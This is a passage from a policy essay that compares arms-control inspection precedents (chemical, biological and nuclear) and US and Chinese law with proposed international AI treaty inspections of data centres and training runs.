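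The United States could get these terms because it didn't have to accept inspections at all. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons doesn't oblige the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept IAEA safeguards, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol Bulletin* (2008) notes. During the treaty negotiations, industrial countries without nuclear weapons objected to inspections that the nuclear powers would escape. In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear sites to inspection too, except those with direct national security significance. In *22 USC 8101*, Congress still describes the Additional Protocol as "completely voluntary" for the United States.

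The exclusion does little harm to nuclear verification, because nobody is trying to establish that the United States has no nuclear weapons. But both MIRI drafts ban the same training runs for every member, so a similar exclusion in an AI treaty would hide some of the computers that inspectors most need to check. Members of such a treaty would be more like countries without nuclear weapons, which get managed access under the model protocol but no exclusion.

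### The American law on chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no class of members special privileges, and it forbids reservations to its articles. The United States therefore put its exemptions into the 1998 act that implements the convention. A section of the act, now part of the U.S. Code, lets the president refuse an inspection of "any facility in the United States". The president only has to determine that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United ...".

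In *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter written in 2005, the international lawyer Masahiko Asada says that refusing a challenge inspection would be legal under American law but would still breach the convention. He cites a 1932 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice for the settled rule that a state can't use its own constitution to escape a treaty obligation.

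The act also bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The convention allows analysis at approved laboratories in other countries, which gives the accuser some assurance that the host hasn't influenced the result. Some approved laboratories are American, so inspectors could still have samples analyzed, but other governments would have to trust a laboratory on the suspect's territory. A similar ban would do less harm to AI inspections if inspectors controlled the test machine, because they could examine a model on the developer's premises.

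The act requires the government to ask the owner of private premises for consent, which the owner can refuse without giving a reason. If the owner refuses, the government must get a warrant from a judge. For a routine inspection, this is an administrative warrant, which mainly requires the government to show that the OPCW chose the site under the convention's rules. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team.

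Supporters of the convention objected to the refusal power and the sample ban while Congress was considering them. They argued that blocking a challenge inspection would violate a basic premise of the convention, and that its inspections would become less effective if other countries passed similar laws (Congressional Research Service, 2002). They had hoped to revise the provisions in negotiations between the House and the Senate, but they never took place because Congress attached the bill unchanged to a large spending act.

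India passed a similar provision two years later, in section 4 of its *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*. The government can refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the inspection contrary to India's national security or economic interests. This power covers fewer sites than the American one but allows refusal on broader grounds. Production facilities are also among the most important places for inspectors to see under the convention. The act doesn't mention the American law, so the resemblance and timing are only weak evidence that India copied it.

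The evidence of resentment is clearer. At the convention's first review conference in 2003, the United States accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons. Iran denied it and accused the United States of violating the convention too, including through its implementing law. Asada suggests that fear of a retaliatory request may be one reason the United States has never asked for a challenge inspection. If Iran had responded by demanding to inspect an American base, the president would have had to admit the inspectors or openly breach the convention. The refusal power may therefore have made the inspections less useful to the United States as well.

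### The failed biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides for no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a 218-page compromise. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) reports that statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported it as the basis for a final decision. On 25 July, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not accept the text even with changes. The talks collapsed that summer (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

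Part of Mahley's case was that visits could expose company secrets. According to the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), a plant's total capacity can reveal the size of its market and its likely profits, and an ordinary-looking arrangement of equipment may be what makes it more efficient than its rivals. To protect these secrets, a company would have to cover so much that it might look guilty, and it still couldn't be sure what a trained visitor had inferred. A competitor or hostile government could also make a false accusation that the company could answer only by revealing its secrets.

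Mahley also wanted to protect research into defences against germ weapons, since the United States had the largest such programme that any negotiating state had described. A complete list of these projects might show an attacker which diseases the country was least prepared for. But if the protocol let governments leave some projects off the list, a violator could use the same exemption to hide weapons work.

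Secrecy was only one of the objections. Mahley said that thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites could be relevant to the convention, and that even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not produce useful and complete information. So better confidentiality rules alone would not have won American support. Some other governments were demanding an end to export controls on biological technology, which might have blocked the protocol even if the United States had accepted it.

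Pearson and colleagues replied that several American concerns had "no basis in the actual composite Protocol text". They also listed the working papers the United States submitted during the talks, including a 1998 proposal on access and on measures to prevent abuse during investigations. The Protocol text already contained a strong form of managed access, since the host would decide how much visitors could see on a routine visit to a declared site. *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that the European Union, Russia, Brazil and others were disappointed, and that Cuba and Iran were the harshest critics.

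British trial inspections gave supporters of managed access some evidence. During the 1990s Britain held practice inspections at pharmaceutical and other biological sites, and reported that hosts could protect commercial secrets this way. It had earlier tested the method at its military sites during the negotiations on chemical weapons. The trials showed that a prepared host could hide a good deal from visitors, but they were a weaker test of what a hostile expert could infer, because the hosts and visitors were cooperating.

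The supporters' reply also made it harder to answer Mahley's other objection, that routine visits would rarely catch a determined government. A host that can decide what visitors see can keep its secrets fairly safe, but it can also hide a violation. Mahley was probably too pessimistic about protecting ordinary companies, but had a better case about catching violations.

Mahley argued that chemical weapons were easier to inspect than biological ones because their main ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable plants, while almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do forbidden work. AI falls between the two. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, but a cluster just above the MIRI monitoring threshold could fit in a university basement. AI may also divide governments as biology did. In 2001, one delegation wanted to delete the protection for proprietary information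 because it concerned "only a few advanced countries". Even fewer countries have a leading AI developer to protect.

### Sensitive data centres under Article VII(5)

Article VII(5) of the MIRI report's draft lets the CTB vary its checks between clusters according to how likely each is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. Sensitive sites might have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors, and stricter security during visits. Scher and colleagues give the example of military and intelligence computers that exceed the monitoring threshold but have nothing to do with AI. They hope less invasive checks would make the treaty easier to accept, but admit that treating sites differently could weaken it if states see this as "unfair".

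The two criteria work well together for a military computer that only forecasts the weather, which is sensitive but unlikely to train a forbidden model. They conflict at a military AI cluster, where AI work is likely, which favors more checks, but the site is sensitive, which favors fewer people. The draft doesn't specify which criterion should prevail, define sensitivity, or require a state to give evidence for it. The CTB would coordinate the arrangements, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so either could resist a stricter approach at its own sites.

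A state would therefore have good reason to call its main AI cluster sensitive, and the claim might be true, since the same chips can summarise intelligence reports and answer customers' questions. Scher and colleagues also mention that other agreements might treat AI data centres as military facilities because of the danger they pose. Under such an agreement, almost every large site would qualify for the lighter physical access.

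Even a small exemption would leave room for a violation. Suppose a defence ministry rents 2,000 of the 100,000 H100s at a commercial site and keeps inspectors away from them. At half speed and with low-precision arithmetic, those chips could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in about six days, or some 60 times a year. To prevent an unchecked group of chips from reaching the limit within a year, the treaty would have to keep it below about 32 H100s, or four servers, and few armed forces would want an exemption that small.

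The draft's main safeguard is Article VII(3), which requires operators to switch off chips when the CTB can't get enough assurance about their use. Under this rule, a sensitive site would be monitored by different methods but held to the same standard. Until remote monitoring is harder to defeat, the site would have to admit foreign inspectors or leave its chips idle. A defence ministry is unlikely to accept either, and its government could use its veto to protect an arrangement that the CTB considered too weak.

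A workable rule might let a site have secrecy or fast connections between its chips, but not both. The state could keep foreigners away from the servers if it divided the servers into small groups joined by slow cables, an arrangement Article VII(4) already allows the CTB to require. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing the work. The military could still run existing models, but it would have to do any approved training at a site with fuller inspections. The register would still show the cluster's location and size.

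The other drafts have no obvious military exemption. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines monitored clusters to include "every supercomputer", with no exception for military ones. Miotti and Wasil, Scholefield and colleagues, and Forethought base their limits on the computation used in training, whoever owns the computer. On their face, these limits would apply to defence ministries as well as companies.

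Governments have exempted defence from the AI rules they have adopted. The Council of Europe's convention on AI leaves out national defence, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Negotiators would probably ask for a similar exemption in a treaty on dangerous AI. It would do far more damage there, because a model that could escape human control would be no safer if an army owned it.

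### What an American company could argue

American companies would keep their constitutional rights during inspections, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty can't override the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and in 1978 the court applied it to government safety inspections of business premises. If the owner refuses entry, the inspector generally needs a warrant. A judge can issue one for a routine inspection under a neutral plan without evidence that the company has broken the law.

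The court allows an exception for industries with a long history of close regulation. In 2015 it said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a vehicle scrapyard. The government could argue that AI data centres should become the fifth because a treaty would license and monitor them closely. A company could reply that its industry has no such history, and that the court refused to add hotels in the 2015 case. No court has settled this question for AI.

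A warrant may be harder to get for a challenge inspection. A judge can issue one within the 24 hours that the MIRI drafts allow, but might decide that an anonymous tip doesn't amount to probable cause, even if the council has accepted it as credible information. If the judge refused, the United States would have to disobey the judge or break the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention largely avoids this conflict because a clause makes the access it requires subject to each state's constitutional rules on property and searches. Asada records that the United States pressed for this clause, and warns that states could use it to limit access. The MIRI drafts contain no such clause in their articles on challenge inspections.

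Britain, France, Canada and Australia provide for warrants when an owner refuses to admit inspectors, while Japan's chemical weapons law fines the owner. A fine may be enough to get inspectors into a chemical plant, but an AI developer with a secret worth a billion dollars might prefer to pay it. An AI treaty would need to require members to have a legal means of forcing entry.

The Fifth Amendment gives companies a claim to compensation when the government takes their property for public use. In a 1984 case about pesticides, the Supreme Court held that such property can include trade secrets, but that a company generally has no claim if it submitted its data in return for a licence and knew in advance how the government could use or disclose them. It is unclear who would win if a developer sought compensation for having to submit training code before a run. The government would probably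 rely on the 1984 decision. The developer could answer that permission to write and run software on its own computers is not a benefit granted by the state, and that sharing the code with China goes well beyond ordinary regulation.

Companies might have a separate claim that permanent inspectors amount to a taking of their property. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for part of the year. It distinguished this from health and safety inspections required as a condition of a permit. Foreign officials stationed in a server hall for years would resemble both in some ways. Scher and colleagues mention Fifth Amendment compensation only as a way for the government to gather AI chips in monitored sites, and don't discuss payment for lost secrets.

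Trade-secret law would give developers only limited protection. It punishes theft and unauthorised disclosure, so it could apply to an inspector who sold a developer's code to a rival, unless the inspector had immunity. But if Congress approved the treaty and passed a law to implement it, the disclosures the treaty required would be authorised. A developer would therefore struggle to accuse the Chinese government of stealing code that the CTB had to give it under Article X(4)(b).

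The 1998 chemical weapons act gives companies a better remedy by letting them sue the United States government for compensation if an inspector takes or reveals their confidential information without authorisation. A company must give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy. The company must then present enough evidence to support its claim, which the government then has to disprove. If the government loses, the act provides for sanctions of at least ten years against the person responsible, so that the government can try to recover the money.

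A similar law for AI would let a developer sue at home, against a defendant that could afford to pay. It would also give the government a strong financial reason to supervise inspectors closely. But compensation for a leading developer's training methods could run into billions of dollars, and Congress might cap it. Payment also wouldn't undo the loss of a national lead in AI, the loss the government would care about most.

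### Chinese secrecy and data laws

In China, the main legal obstacle would be state control over information. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers science, technology and the economy as well as defence. Officials must approve the transfer of state secrets to foreigners. The Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official permission. A Chinese developer therefore couldn't simply open its training data to an American inspector.

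These laws don't prevent China from accepting inspections. The Data Security Law requires the authorities to handle foreign requests in line with China's treaties, and China has hosted hundreds of OPCW inspections. It is less clear whether a treaty inspector would count as a foreign law enforcement official, or whether each request for data would need separate approval. If each request did need approval, officials could delay an inspection without formally refusing it.

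The report draft increases the legal risk because its inspectors could include foreign intelligence officers. China's counter-espionage law, broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security and interests. An American official who copied notes from a Chinese training log could fear arrest even if the treaty required the copying. Inspectors would need explicit immunity for their official work, as they have under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

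The American and Chinese legal systems could also delay inspections in very different ways. In the United States, a company could challenge an inspection in open court, and the Chinese government could follow the case. In China, a company would have much less power to resist its own government, but the government could classify the information and give no public explanation. Each country might mistake the other's legal procedure for an excuse to delay.

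Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring both governments to exchange their implementing laws before the treaty takes effect. Congress passed the American chemical weapons act in October 1998, about 18 months after the convention came into force, by which time other members could do little except complain. If China saw a presidential right of refusal in a draft American law, or the United States saw an approval requirement in a Chinese one, that government could still decline to join.
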